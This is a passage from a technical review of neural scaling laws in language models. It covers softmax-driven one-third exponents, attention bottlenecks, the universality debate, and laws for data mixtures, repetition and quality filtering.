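| 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | 2.44 | 1.36 | 8 |
| The same, unequal probabilities | 2.17 | 0.85 | 74 |

In a scale-free graph, a few hubs have very many neighbours, and the share of nodes with k neighbours falls as a power of k, here k^−3. The walk visits the hubs more often, so the node frequencies also follow a power law. The data exponent hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.74. Making the probabilities of the moves from each node fall exponentially with rank made no difference on a graph of this size.

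The size of the graph mattered much more, but the exponents for the largest graph are less reliable because the squared error of the power-law fit with equal probabilities was about 4,500 times larger than on the 8,192-node graph. Barkeshli and colleagues also report that the results on random graphs depended on a careful search over training settings.

### What counting would achieve

A simple program could learn the walk by counting. For each node v, it records how often each neighbour came next and uses these shares as its predictions. If v has d_v neighbours and makes up a fraction p_v of the tokens, the program has about p_v·n observations from which to estimate d_v − 1 free probabilities. The excess loss at v is then about

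(d_v − 1)/(2·p_v·n)

To average over nodes, we multiply by p_v, which cancels:

L − E ≈ Σ (d_v − 1)/(2n)

For the main graph this is about 49,000/n. Once every edge has appeared many times in the data, the program's data exponent is 1 regardless of the node frequencies. Rare nodes have larger errors, but they come up less often in the test.

A power law without power-law data is therefore unsurprising. Hutter's model with a finite list and noisy labels also gives 1/n, as does the variance-limited regime of Bahri and colleagues. The transformers' exponent is surprising, however, because it was 0.75 rather than 1. With ten times the data, the counting program's excess loss falls by 90%, while at an exponent of 0.75 the transformer's falls by 82%. The counting program achieves the faster rate on the same data, so the slower rate must come from the network or its training.

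Barkeshli and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. They suggest that power laws may develop in the network's internal activations during training. In that case, the spectral theories could still apply, but the spectrum would come from learning.

### From word pairs to real text

The same team then moved from random walks to language in steps. They generated the simplest text from a table of word pairs in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This amounts to a random walk on a graph with about 50,000 tokens as nodes and 33 million weighted edges. For text of intermediate complexity, they sampled from one- and two-layer transformers they had trained on the same collection. The learners were always two-layer transformers with a context of 50 tokens.

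| Training text | Estimated floor (nats) | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer's output | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer's output | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The parameter exponent fell by half from word pairs to the richer texts, while the data exponent changed less. The training method also affected both exponents. These runs used maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width of the network. With the standard parameterisation, twice the context and larger batches, two-layer models trained on real text had a parameter exponent of 0.35 and a data exponent of 0.51. Across all the runs on real text, including four-layer models, the data exponent ranged from 0.36 to 0.55.

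### How a softmax slows learning

The last step before a language model's output is a softmax, which converts a score for each possible token, called a logit, into a probability. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Finite logits never give a probability of exactly 1, so a model can become nearly certain only by making the differences between logits very large. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, argue that this is why the loss falls so slowly.

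The simplest case is a model that already ranks the options correctly and only has to become confident. The correct answer is always the top option, so the floor is zero. Write σ for the standard deviation of the model's logits, and σ·Δ for the difference between its two highest logits. If we ignore the other options, the model gives the top one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−σΔ)), and its loss on this sample is

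ln(1 + e^(−σΔ))

This is almost zero when Δ is well above 1/σ, so only samples with nearly tied options still contribute to the loss. If Δ has a density ρ near zero, the share of such samples is about ρ/σ. Averaging over all samples gives

L ≈ A/σ, with A = ρ·π²/12

Gradient descent increases σ in proportion to the slope of the loss. As before, let T be the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, and let c be a constant. Then

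dσ/dT = −c·dL/dσ = c·A/σ²

Integrating gives σ ≈ (3·c·A·T)^(1/3), and therefore

L ∝ T^(−1/3)

Halving the loss requires doubling σ, which makes the gradient four times smaller. Each halving therefore takes eight times as much training as the one before.

In terms of the loss, the rate is dL/dT = −(c/A²)·L⁴. This is the rule without a clock for β = 1/3, since 1 + 1/β = 4. The steep dependence on the excess loss was an assumption in that rule, but here it follows from the softmax. At a constant learning rate and batch size, the data exponent is therefore also 1/3. Late in training, most samples contribute almost nothing because the model is already confident about them. A sample's usefulness here depends on how close its top options are, while in the theories of items and skills it depends on which rare things the model has not yet learned.

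### When the one-third law holds

The power law applies only while the model is confident but much less confident than the target distribution. If the target is nearly flat, the softmax behaves almost linearly and the loss falls exponentially. Liu and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained a one-layer network to imitate a fixed one with 128 output options. They varied the spread of the fixed network's logits from about 0.6 to 600, and the exponent approached 1/3 as the spread grew.

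The derivation also requires a positive density of near ties. Liu and colleagues expect this of language because, for example, "dog" and "cat" may be about equally likely after the prompt "my favourite pet is a". If every Δ were the same positive number, the loss and its gradient would both shrink in proportion to e^(−σΔ), and the loss would fall as 1/T. The random walk with equal probabilities also lacks a continuous range of near ties, because every node is either one of the equally likely neighbours or impossible. Its exponents of 0.68 and more therefore do not contradict the derivation, but they show that softmax does not always give an exponent of 1/3.

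Liu and colleagues then gave the inputs power-law spectra of varying steepness, and the exponent stayed at 1/3. But when they removed the softmax and trained the logits directly with squared error, the spectrum determined the curve and its exponent, as in other linear models.

The derivation assumes that the model ranks the options correctly from the start. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) solves a one-layer model that also has to learn the ranking from fresh random samples. At a fixed learning rate, both the loss and the share of wrong answers fall with an exponent of 1/3. The loss falls slowly because the model's confidence grows slowly. Errors persist because the randomness of each update keeps disturbing the ranking, and without this randomness the error rate would fall faster than any power law.

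The exponents therefore change with the learning-rate schedule. If the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, the exponent for errors rises to 0.42 and the exponent for the loss falls to 0.17. The loss still has an exponent of 1/3 when measured against T.

### Width and depth

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) combine the law for training time with two laws for model size. The width m is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, and the depth ℓ is its number of layers.

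Language models represent many more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and Liu and Gore expect the resulting loss to fall as 1/m.

For depth, Liu and Gore argue that most layers make similar small corrections to the same representation. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers makes the squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. If the layers instead followed the successive steps of one smooth process, the squared error would in theory be proportional to ℓ^−3, but they cite experiments that favour averaging.

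The full formula is

L = E + c_T/T^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12·m²·ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, both grow as N^(1/3), which gives a parameter exponent of 1/3. The coefficients c_m and c_ℓ determine the best ratio of width to depth, m/ℓ = c_m/(2·c_ℓ). When computation is divided optimally between parameters and data, the excess loss falls as computation to the power −1/6, so halving the excess loss takes 64 times as much computation.

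The two-layer runs of Barkeshli and colleagues varied only the width, so they can be used to check the law for width. Most of these models' parameters are in the table that converts tokens to vectors, which grows in proportion to the width m. A loss that falls as 1/m should therefore give a parameter exponent between about 0.6 and 1. The measured exponent was 0.98 for word pairs but only 0.35 to 0.50 for real text. The formula describes large, well-trained models, so some of these networks may have been too small for it to apply.

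### The fits to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer

The Pythia models are useful for testing the law for training time because their developers released many checkpoints from each run. Liu and Gore measured the loss of eight models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about two million tokens of web text. They fixed the exponent at 1/3 and fitted a coefficient and a final loss for each model. After they subtracted the final losses, the curves nearly coincided. When they fitted the exponent too, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four representative models.

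Kühn and colleagues reproduced the Pythia exponents but found that moving either end of the fitted range by one checkpoint could change the exponent by considerably more than the statistical error. They also measured how often a model's top prediction was not the actual next token. The exponent for this error rate was compatible with 1/3 for the largest model, while the curves for two smaller models were somewhat steeper.

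The evidence for width and depth is weaker. Liu and Gore fitted the three constants E, c_m and c_ℓ to the final losses of only six Pythia models. The reconstructed Chinchilla data cover more shapes, and the formula fitted them well after Liu and Gore excluded runs with very little training. The fit gave an optimal width-to-depth ratio of about 64, close to that of the actual models. In Farseer, a family of models that other researchers trained to study scaling, width is exactly proportional to depth, so their effects cannot be separated. Exponents of 1/3 for parameters and data also fitted these models well.

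The Chinchilla exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are both close to 1/3, and so is the originally published data exponent of 0.28. But skills with s = 0.5 or a smooth surface of 12 dimensions would also give a data exponent of 1/3. The distinctive prediction is that the exponent stays the same when the data change. Fits to a few collections of general web text hardly test this. Even within the Chinchilla data, the exponent varied from 0.3 to 0.6 across model sizes.

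### Attention as the bottleneck

The Pythia measurements also raised a problem for the original mechanism. In the derivation, the loss falls because the logits keep growing. In the Pythia models, the spread of the output logits grew with an exponent close to 1/3 at first and then levelled off, yet the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attributed the later fall in loss to changes in the direction of the weights, which their derivation does not cover.

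By their estimate for language, the output softmax could also produce the power law over only a short range. If logits follow a bell curve, the law begins at a spread of about 4.6, and matching the entropy of text requires a spread of at least 6.9. T grows as the cube of the spread, so it increases only 3.4-fold between these values. Real logits do not follow a bell curve, and some continuations are much more certain than average, so the actual range may be longer.

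In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (September 2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore looked for the bottleneck in attention instead. Each of a transformer's many attention heads uses its own softmax to weight the tokens in the context. A head that has to focus on one token must learn a peaked distribution, just as the output does.

The first model was a small network with one softmax in the middle and another at the output. The loss fell as T^(−1/3) whenever at least one softmax had to learn a sharply peaked distribution, and could fall much faster when neither did. If only the middle softmax had a peaked target, the output logits stopped growing early, while the middle logits continued to grow as T^(1/3).

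The exponent does not depend on cross-entropy, so it can also arise in the middle of a network. The share of samples with nearly tied options is proportional to 1/σ, and each of these samples adds a limited amount to the loss. The average loss therefore falls as 1/σ for any reasonable measure of error, including squared error, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Liu and colleagues proved this for models that already rank the options correctly.

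In the largest Pythia model, they found that many attention heads in the later layers had sharply peaked distributions. Late in training, the logits of some of these heads grew with exponents close to 1/3, while the output logits did not. OLMo, another family of open models, showed the same pattern.

They also trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to match the logits of an already trained copy, using squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The spread of the output logits levelled off as expected, but the logits of some attention heads kept growing at roughly the predicted rate, and the loss had a tail with an exponent near 1/3.

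The experiment shows that the output softmax cannot be the only bottleneck, but not that attention causes the power law, because the attention softmaxes remained in place and nobody checked whether the curve changes without them. Squared error on logits can also produce a power law when the data have a power-law spectrum. The growth of the attention logits is better evidence for attention's role, since the spectral explanation does not predict it.

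### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore borrow the term "universality" from physics, where very different systems can share the same exponents because these do not depend on microscopic details. They propose that current language models belong to one universality class. If so, the data and the details of the architecture would affect only the coefficients, and research should concentrate on lowering these.

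They also conclude that the number of optimisation steps, rather than the amount of unique data, limits training. Once the data are varied enough, a developer could keep reducing the loss by taking more steps, possibly on repeated text.

The data exponents that Barkeshli and colleagues measured on real text are evidence against a fixed value of 1/3. With maximal update parameterisation, the exponents of 0.36 and 0.41 are within one standard deviation of 1/3, but the standard recipe gave 0.51 and 0.55, with standard deviations of only 0.02. Liu and Gore stress that their law concerns T, and that n and T need not grow together, but this cannot easily explain the higher values. At a fixed batch size, T^(−1/3) becomes n^(−1/2) only if the learning rate rises as the square root of n. Liu and Gore expect n to grow slightly faster than T in practice, which would push the data exponent below 1/3.

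Another possible answer is that small models with little training have not yet reached the regime where the law applies. Liu and Gore use this argument against the lower exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted from language statistics. They suggest that the statistics of the data determine the exponent early in training, when predictions are fairly flat, and that the softmax determines it later. Liu and colleagues add that Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract the floor. The argument about regimes is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless researchers can say in advance when the later regime begins.

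Theories based on data also have a reply. Kühn and colleagues calculated what happens when a model has to learn many separate sub-tasks whose frequencies fall as k^−(1+s), and the error on each eventually falls with an exponent of 1/3. At a fixed learning rate, the exponent of the total error is the smaller of

1/3 and s/(1+s)

If s is below 1/2, the rare sub-tasks that the model has hardly begun to learn dominate the total, and the exponent is the one Hutter derived. The softmax law still holds for every sub-task, but it cannot be seen in the average.

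The calculation also shows how both sides could be right about different measurements. Suppose a model has room for only the most frequent sub-tasks. Once it has started to learn all of these, its error falls toward a floor as a power law with an exponent of 1/3, and the floor includes the error on the sub-tasks that do not fit. A single Pythia model trained for a long time might behave this way, even if the frequencies of rare skills determined how larger models improve. Kühn and colleagues caution that the fits do not establish that Pythia is in this regime.

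The claim about unique data is easier to test, because repeating text adds steps without adding data. Measurements of repetition by Muennighoff and colleagues and by Chai and Xiong support the claim only for the first few epochs. Cagnetta and colleagues tuned the number of passes through the text, so more steps on the same text would not have helped their models. The loss still fell approximately as a power of the number of distinct tokens. The softmax law cannot explain that curve, because its derivation assumes an unlimited supply of fresh samples.

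## Mixing data of differing usefulness

If Liu and Gore are right that exponents do not depend on the data, two pools of text can differ only in their coefficients and floors, and a mixture has the same exponent as each pool alone. If exponents do depend on the data, as most of the other theories imply, predicting the loss on a mixture requires a rule for combining the pools' exponents. The theories imply different rules, and the learning curves of the separate pools do not show which one is right.

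### Three rules applied to one mixture

A hypothetical example shows how much the predictions can differ. Suppose that after n samples, training on pool A alone gives a loss of n^−0.18 and training on pool B alone gives n^−0.10, using the exponents that Goyal and colleagues fitted to their best and worst image-caption pools. The loss floor is zero and no sample repeats. After a million samples, the loss is 0.083 with pool A and 0.251 with pool B. Now suppose a model trains on a million samples in random order, half from each pool.

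Under the clock rule, which is the rate rule of Goyal and colleagues, a sample from a pool with exponent β removes a fraction β/n of the loss, and an even mixture has the average of the two exponents. The loss is therefore

L = n^−0.14 = 0.145

This assumes that a sample's worth depends on how many samples came before it, whichever pool they came from.

Under the clock-free rule, a sample's effect depends only on its pool and the current loss. For these two pools the average rate is

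dL/dn = −(1/2)·(0.18·L^6.56 + 0.10·L^11)

At a loss of 0.5, a sample from A removes 39 times as much as one from B, and at a loss of 0.1 about 50,000 times as much. Pool B soon contributes almost nothing, and the model improves as if it had seen only the half million samples from A:

L ≈ (n/2)^−0.18 = 0.094

This assumes that a single number describes the state of the model and that both pools lower the same loss.

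The pools might instead teach unrelated things, such as two languages, with a test set that contains equal amounts of both. Call this the separate-halves rule. Each half of the test set improves only with samples from its own pool, so

L = (1/2)·[(n/2)^−0.18 + (n/2)^−0.10] = (1/2)·(0.094 + 0.269) = 0.182

Here the curve for a single pool shows the loss on test items of the same kind as that pool, which a developer measures by holding back part of each pool. The rule also assumes that the model has enough capacity for both halves.

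| Samples n | Clock rule | Clock-free rule | Separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.380 | 0.326 | 0.432 |
| 1 million | 0.145 | 0.094 | 0.182 |
| 1 billion | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| 1 trillion | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.038 |

The mixture's exponent is the average of the two exponents under the clock rule. It approaches the larger exponent under the clock-free rule and the smaller one under the separate-halves rule, so the three rules' predictions differ more as n grows.

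The best mix also depends on the rule. Until fresh samples run out, training on A alone is best under both the clock rule and the clock-free rule. Under the separate-halves rule, the best share of A is about 40% for a million samples and 20% for a trillion, because the slower half of the test set accounts for more of the loss as the number of samples grows.

### Information about separate directions

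In a linear model, the state of training is a list of errors, one for each direction in the data, so neither n nor the total loss determines how useful a sample is. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of mixing data in this case. The model is evaluated on a target pool and can train on both that pool and an auxiliary one. The correct answers follow the same function in both pools, but the amount the inputs vary along each direction differs between them.

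In one of their simulations, the variance along direction j is j^−3.2 in the target pool and j^−1.2 in the auxiliary pool. An auxiliary sample then carries j² times as much information about direction j as a target sample does. Leaving out constant factors, a learner that fits the first m directions from n target samples and n_2 auxiliary samples has an excess loss of

Σ 1/(n + n_2·j²) (over j ≤ m) + m^−3.4

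The sum is the loss from errors in estimating m coefficients from noisy labels, and the last term is the loss from the directions left out. With target samples alone, the sum is m/n. The best m is then proportional to n^0.23, and the excess loss falls as n^−0.77. With auxiliary samples alone, the sum stays below a constant times 1/n_2 however large m is, so the excess loss falls as 1/n_2.

Now let n_2 grow as n^0.75, which gives about 32,000 auxiliary samples for a million target samples. The target samples mainly determine the first five or six directions, and the auxiliary samples determine the rest. The excess loss falls as n^−0.875, faster than the n^−0.75 that either set gives alone.

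Wu and colleagues proved that, in their power-law model, a mixture has a better exponent than either pool only if the powers describing the two spectra differ by more than 1, with the auxiliary variances falling more slowly. The auxiliary pool must also grow more slowly than the target pool, but not too slowly. If both pools grow in fixed proportion, the mixture has the exponent of the more informative pool, and the other pool affects only the coefficient. The clock-free rule gives the same result.

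They also trained a language model with 81.5 million parameters on between 4 and 20 million tokens from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, together with text from six other sources. When the amount of auxiliary text grew as the 1.25 power of the amount of target text, the loss on StackExchange text fell faster with the mixture than with either part alone. Powers of 0.75 and 1.75 did not noticeably improve the rate. These results agree with the theory that the relative growth of the pools matters, but the theory places the useful range of powers below 1. A fivefold range of data is also too narrow to measure an exponent well.

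### Samples whose value fades at different rates

Of these rules, only the clock rule predicts that the relative worth of a sample from each pool stays constant as n grows. In the example with pools A and B, one more sample from either pool lowers the loss under that rule by an amount proportional to n^−1.14. Under the clock-free rule, the effect of a sample from A falls as n^−1.18 and that of a sample from B as n^−1.98. Under the separate-halves rule, the powers are −1.18 and −1.10, and a sample from A is worth more at first, but a sample from B is worth more after about 3,100 samples.

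The single-sample measurements by Covert and colleagues can test this. Besides film reviews, they used photographs from CIFAR-10 and particle-physics measurements from MiniBooNE. For the reviews and photographs, the classifiers used features from pretrained networks. Power laws with a separate coefficient and exponent for each sample accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation in average contributions, depending on the data and the classifier.

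The powers varied enough between samples for their curves to cross. If two samples are equally valuable in a training set of 100 and their values fall as n^−1 and n^−1.5, the first is worth ten times as much as the second in a set of 10,000. The 20 film reviews that most improved a set of 100 were not the best choice for a set of 1,000, as was also true of the images that Covert and colleagues added to small and large sets. Choosing samples had no clear effect on the particle-physics data at the smaller size, where chosen samples raised accuracy by 0.47 percentage points and random ones by 0.44.

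These results contradict the clock rule as a rule for individual samples, but they don't decide between the other two. They also raise a problem for any rule that gives each sample a fixed utility. The powers fitted with different classifiers were only weakly correlated (0.26 to 0.50 on reviews and photographs, −0.04 to 0.18 on the particle-physics data), so how quickly a sample loses its value depends on the learner as well as the sample. The measurements are averages over random training sets, so they don't show how much a sample adds to a set that already contains something similar.

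### Choosing samples instead of drawing them

If samples differ in value, a developer can try to train only on the valuable ones. Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that pruning the training data can make improvement faster than the usual power law, and close to exponential. Ardalani and colleagues cite this result as a contrast to their own filters, which they applied once before training.

For example, suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 from points labelled "above" or "below". With random points, the gap around the threshold shrinks as 1/n, because a new point rarely falls inside it. If every new point lies in the middle of the gap, each one halves it, and 20 points narrow it as much as about two million random ones. However, finding a point inside a gap that narrow takes a pool of about a million candidates, so the gap shrinks exponentially with the number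 of samples used for training, but not with the number collected.

Selecting training data can't always remove the power law. With item frequencies of 1/(k(k + 1)), Hutter's memorising learner has an error of 0.00089 after a million random samples. If the million samples are instead drawn evenly from the 70,000 most common items, the error is 0.000015, and if they show each of the million most common items once, it is 0.000001. This last method makes the error fall as 1/n instead of n^−1/2, which is still a power law, because the items left out have a heavy tail and learning one item doesn't help with another. Wu and colleagues cite similar work by Medvedev and colleagues on a memorisation model, in which changing the training proportions also improved the exponent.

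### Laws fitted to mixtures

Developers who need to choose a mixture usually fit a formula to many small training runs. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, extended the Chinchilla formula in this way. If h_i is the share of training data from domain i, their additive law for the loss on a chosen kind of test text is

L = E + 1/(Σ C_i·h_i^(g_i)) + A/N^α + B/n^β

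where C_i and g_i are fitted constants for each domain. The mixture changes only the floor. One more sample therefore has the same effect whatever the mixture, provided the shares stay fixed, and the best mixture is the same at every scale. In a second version, the joint law, A and B also depend on the shares, so the best mixture changes with scale. Neither version changes the exponents.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters trained on up to 46 billion tokens from seven domains. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on up to 150 billion tokens. The average error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint law. The additive law's error ranged from 0.31% on web text to 4.45% on Wikipedia. Both laws also worked for models trained on images and text, with average errors between 0.6% and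 2.6%.

Letting the exponents depend on the mixture too reduced the error from 1.30% to 1.21% for language models, reduced it slightly for vision models and increased it slightly for models of mixed images and text. This is weak evidence that the exponents stay fixed. Over a tenfold range of n, a change of 0.02 in β alters the data term by only about 2% at either end if the coefficient adjusts to keep the term the same in the middle. The data term is a small part of the loss, so an error of 1% could hide such a change.

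The floor in the additive law also needs an explanation. A large enough model that can recognise a text's domain should eventually learn every domain with a positive share, so with unlimited data the loss should not depend on the shares. Shukor and colleagues interpret the floor as the mismatch between the target text and what a model learns from unlimited training on the mixture. Another possibility is that the floor reflects slow learning. Under the separate-halves rule, the loss on domain i contains a term proportional to (h_i·n)^−β. At any fixed n, this term has the same form as a floor proportional to h_i^−β.

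Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derived a formula that contains this term. They assume that all domains share common skills but that each has its own rare ones. The loss on domain i is then

L_i = E_i + c_i·x_i^(−b_i) + A_i·(h_i·n)^(−a_i)

where x_i is how far down domain i's list of skills the model gets. The domains compete for a fixed total capacity, so raising the share of one reduces x_i for the others. The last term is the separate-halves rule, because h_i·n is the number of tokens from domain i.

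If capacity were the only limit, the best training mixture would have the same shares as the test set. The data term moves the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn. Dai and Zheng consider this necessary because in practice the best mixture often differs considerably from the test distribution.

They tested the formula on 64 models with a billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. The average error on held-out mixtures was 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for the additive law, and their formula needed 85 fitted constants instead of 595. All 64 models trained on 25 billion tokens, so this comparison supports how the formula depends on the shares but doesn't test how it depends on n. In separate experiments, they used constants fitted to small runs to choose mixtures for models with up to a billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, and these mixtures worked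 well.

### A scarce pool mixed with a plentiful one

The laws described so far assume that no domain runs out. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied mixtures in which a small target pool repeats while a large generic pool supplies fresh text. They trained models of 101 to 805 million parameters in more than 2,000 runs. The target pools included German, French and Swahili text, mathematical web pages, scientific papers and filtered web text.

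If the target pool has U unique tokens and makes up a share h of training, the model sees each token r = h·n/U times. The formula counts effective data in both pools:

n_eff = (1 − h)·n + τ·U·[1 + K·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/K))]

L = E + B/n_eff^β + g·h

Here τ is the number of generic tokens that one fresh target token is worth, K determines how fast repeats lose value, and g is a penalty on the target share. The term in brackets is Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for a single pool. All pools have the same exponent, so quality enters the formula only through τ. Apart from the penalty, this is the special case of the clock-free rule in which pools differ only in coefficient.

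Sedova and colleagues compared this law with one based on falling utility, in which the loss above the floor is proportional to n^b with

b = (1 − h)·b_0 + h·b_1·δ^(r−1)

This averages the exponents of the two pools, as the clock rule does, and shrinks the target pool's exponent with each repetition. They fitted the laws to the first half of each run and used them to predict the second half. The table gives the share of the variation each law explained, with more weight on runs with many repeats. A negative value means the law did worse than always predicting the average.

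| Target pool | Effective data | Falling utility | Repeats at full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Filtered web text | 0.71 | −0.64 | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia and scientific papers | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The effective-data law predicted the loss better than falling utility did, but the two were nearly equal at choosing mixtures. Compared with the best mixture found by experiment, following the effective-data law wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens, following falling utility wasted 31%, and treating repeats as fresh data wasted 88%. A law can be wrong about the loss and still lead to the right mixture, because the choice depends only on the share at which the loss is lowest.

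The comparison does not quite test the rule that Goyal and colleagues proposed. Their rule applies each epoch's utility only to the samples in that epoch. The formula tested here applies the reduced exponent to the whole count n, as if the early samples had also been less useful, so its predicted loss can rise with more training.

The effective-data law has the opposite fault, because at a fixed share h its predicted loss can never rise. But in runs with many repeats, the measured loss on the target text fell and then rose sharply. Sedova and colleagues found that the rise began at about the same number of repeats r, whatever the share and pool size.

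Mixing also made repetition much less harmful. The best number of repeats grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, whereas a common rule for a single pool is to stop at about four. The fresh generic text apparently limits overfitting to the repeated text. If so, the value of a repeated token depends on what the model reads between repetitions, and a fixed discount for each repetition can't capture that.

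### Quality as a change of level or of slope

A law called InfoLaw treats quality as the amount of information in a token. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, sorted web text into six quality groups, numbered d = 0 for the best 5% to d = 5 for the worst 20%. A model trained on n tokens in total gains

I = Σ f_d·M_d·log n·(1 − e^(−λ·R_d/log n))

where M_d is the number of unique tokens from group d, R_d is how often they appear, and f_d is their information density. The rate λ grows with the size of the model, so repeats lose their value faster for larger models. The loss is then

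L = 3.74·I^−0.0441

The fitted density was e^(−0.922·d), so a fresh token carries about 40% as much information as one from the next better group. Because the scaling law's exponent is small, training on fresh text from the lower group alone would raise the loss by only about 4%. Like the law of Sedova and colleagues, this law is based on effective data, and quality changes its coefficient but not its exponent. It has no floor, which partly explains why its exponent is much lower than Chinchilla's.

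Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted the losses for new mixtures and for models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum error of 0.96%. They measured the loss on five standard benchmarks, not on general text. The errors are small partly because the mixtures differ little in loss. For 25 new mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.76, which is useful for ranking mixtures but leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained. Runs with far more tokens per parameter followed a separate, roughly parallel curve, so I does not fully determine the loss.

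By contrast, when Ardalani and colleagues benchmarked 23 versions of a web corpus, data quality changed the exponent, the coefficient and the floor. Lightly filtered text had a steeper curve than more heavily filtered, deduplicated text, but its data term falls below the other's only somewhere between a few trillion and a few hundred trillion tokens, depending on how the exponents are rounded. The coefficient therefore matters more than the exponent for most training runs.

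The constants also depended on the test text. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked 14 filtered versions by data exponent, the rankings on different test sets had an average correlation of only 0.32. For nine versions containing text that a language model had rewritten, the average correlation was 0.91. A filtered pool therefore doesn't have a single utility, even for one kind of model. We would expect this from the separate-halves rule, since removing a kind of text mainly affects test items of that kind.

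Differences in the fitted constants greatly affect planning. For the amount of computation used to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best number of training tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182 between versions of the data. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the data but reduced the computation needed for a given loss about a hundredfold. These estimates are extrapolated from fits to models with at most 8 billion parameters. The fitted loss floor also fell from 0.50 to 0.05 when the duplicates were removed, so part of the apparent reduction in computation may come from a poorly determined floor.

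### How strict a filter should be

All the laws that discount repeats imply that a filter should become less strict as training gets longer. Sedova and colleagues tested this by mixing web text from different quality bands with unfiltered text. Text between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the broader band from the 90th to the 99th percentile was better. By 30 billion tokens, the broader band had reached a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens.

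With all the pools five times as large, the change came at about 14 billion tokens, and with pools ten times as large, the narrower band stayed ahead throughout. When every pool was cut to the same size, so that all repeated equally often, stricter filtering always gave a lower loss. Broader filters therefore helped in these experiments only because they supplied more unique text.

The mixtures that InfoLaw recommends follow the same pattern. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a source of 500 billion tokens, the best 5% of the text should make up 55% of a run of 300 billion tokens but only 40% of a run of a trillion. In the trillion-token run, the model would see each of the best tokens about 16 times. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the recommendation is about 20 times. These numbers are close to the 15 to 20 repeats that Sedova and colleagues found by experiment. However,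 Liu and colleagues trained a model on a recommended mixture only at 2.5 billion parameters, where the mixture gave a lower loss than the fixed mixtures they compared it with.

The laws make different predictions about text that is less useful on average but covers something the better text lacks. The effective-data laws give each token of such text a fixed, low weight. In the formula of Dai and Zheng, a domain's data term grows without limit as its share approaches zero, so removing the domain greatly increases the predicted loss if the test set includes it. The filtering experiments by Sedova and colleagues can't show which prediction is right, because they measured the loss on the text used to train the quality classifier. That test set gives little weight to anything the filter removes.

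## What an axiom of scaling would have to state

Most proposed explanations treat the excess loss as a sum of parts, which may be items, skills or directions in feature space. Each part improves quickly once training reaches it, and the power law comes from the wide spread of learning times.

Other explanations derive the power law from a single process that slows itself down, such as the growth of confidence under a softmax or the shrinking distance to the nearest sample. In these theories each part of the loss follows the power law, so the average does too.

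### The effective frontier

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, try to derive the laws for parameters, data and training time from one theorem about sums of parts. They call the parts patterns and write

L − E = Σ p_k·q_k

where p_k is the frequency of pattern k and q_k is the share of its loss that remains, from 1 for an unlearned pattern down to 0. The frequencies fall as k^−(1+s). If a rank k* separates the learned patterns from the unlearned ones, the excess loss is proportional to (k*)^−s, as in the quantization model. Each resource pushes this frontier outwards at its own rate:

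- Parameters: k* grows at most in proportion to N.
- Data: k* grows as n^(1/(1+s)), which gives Hutter's exponent s/(1+s). The number of encounters needed to learn a pattern affects only the coefficient.
- Training steps t: k* grows as t^(1/((1+s)·z)), where the time to learn a pattern is proportional to p_k^−z.

The theorem requires a sharp frontier, meaning that the zone of half-learned patterns becomes negligible compared with k* as resources grow. The paper's rule for data doesn't satisfy this. After n samples, q_k is about e^(−n·p_k), which rises from 10% to 90% as p_k falls by a factor of 22. With s = 0.5, the zone of half-learned patterns therefore spans a factor of about 8 in rank, however large n is. The proof also drops a constant term for the loss left on nearly learned patterns. The data exponent is still correct, because Hutter's direct calculation gives it without assuming a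 frontier.

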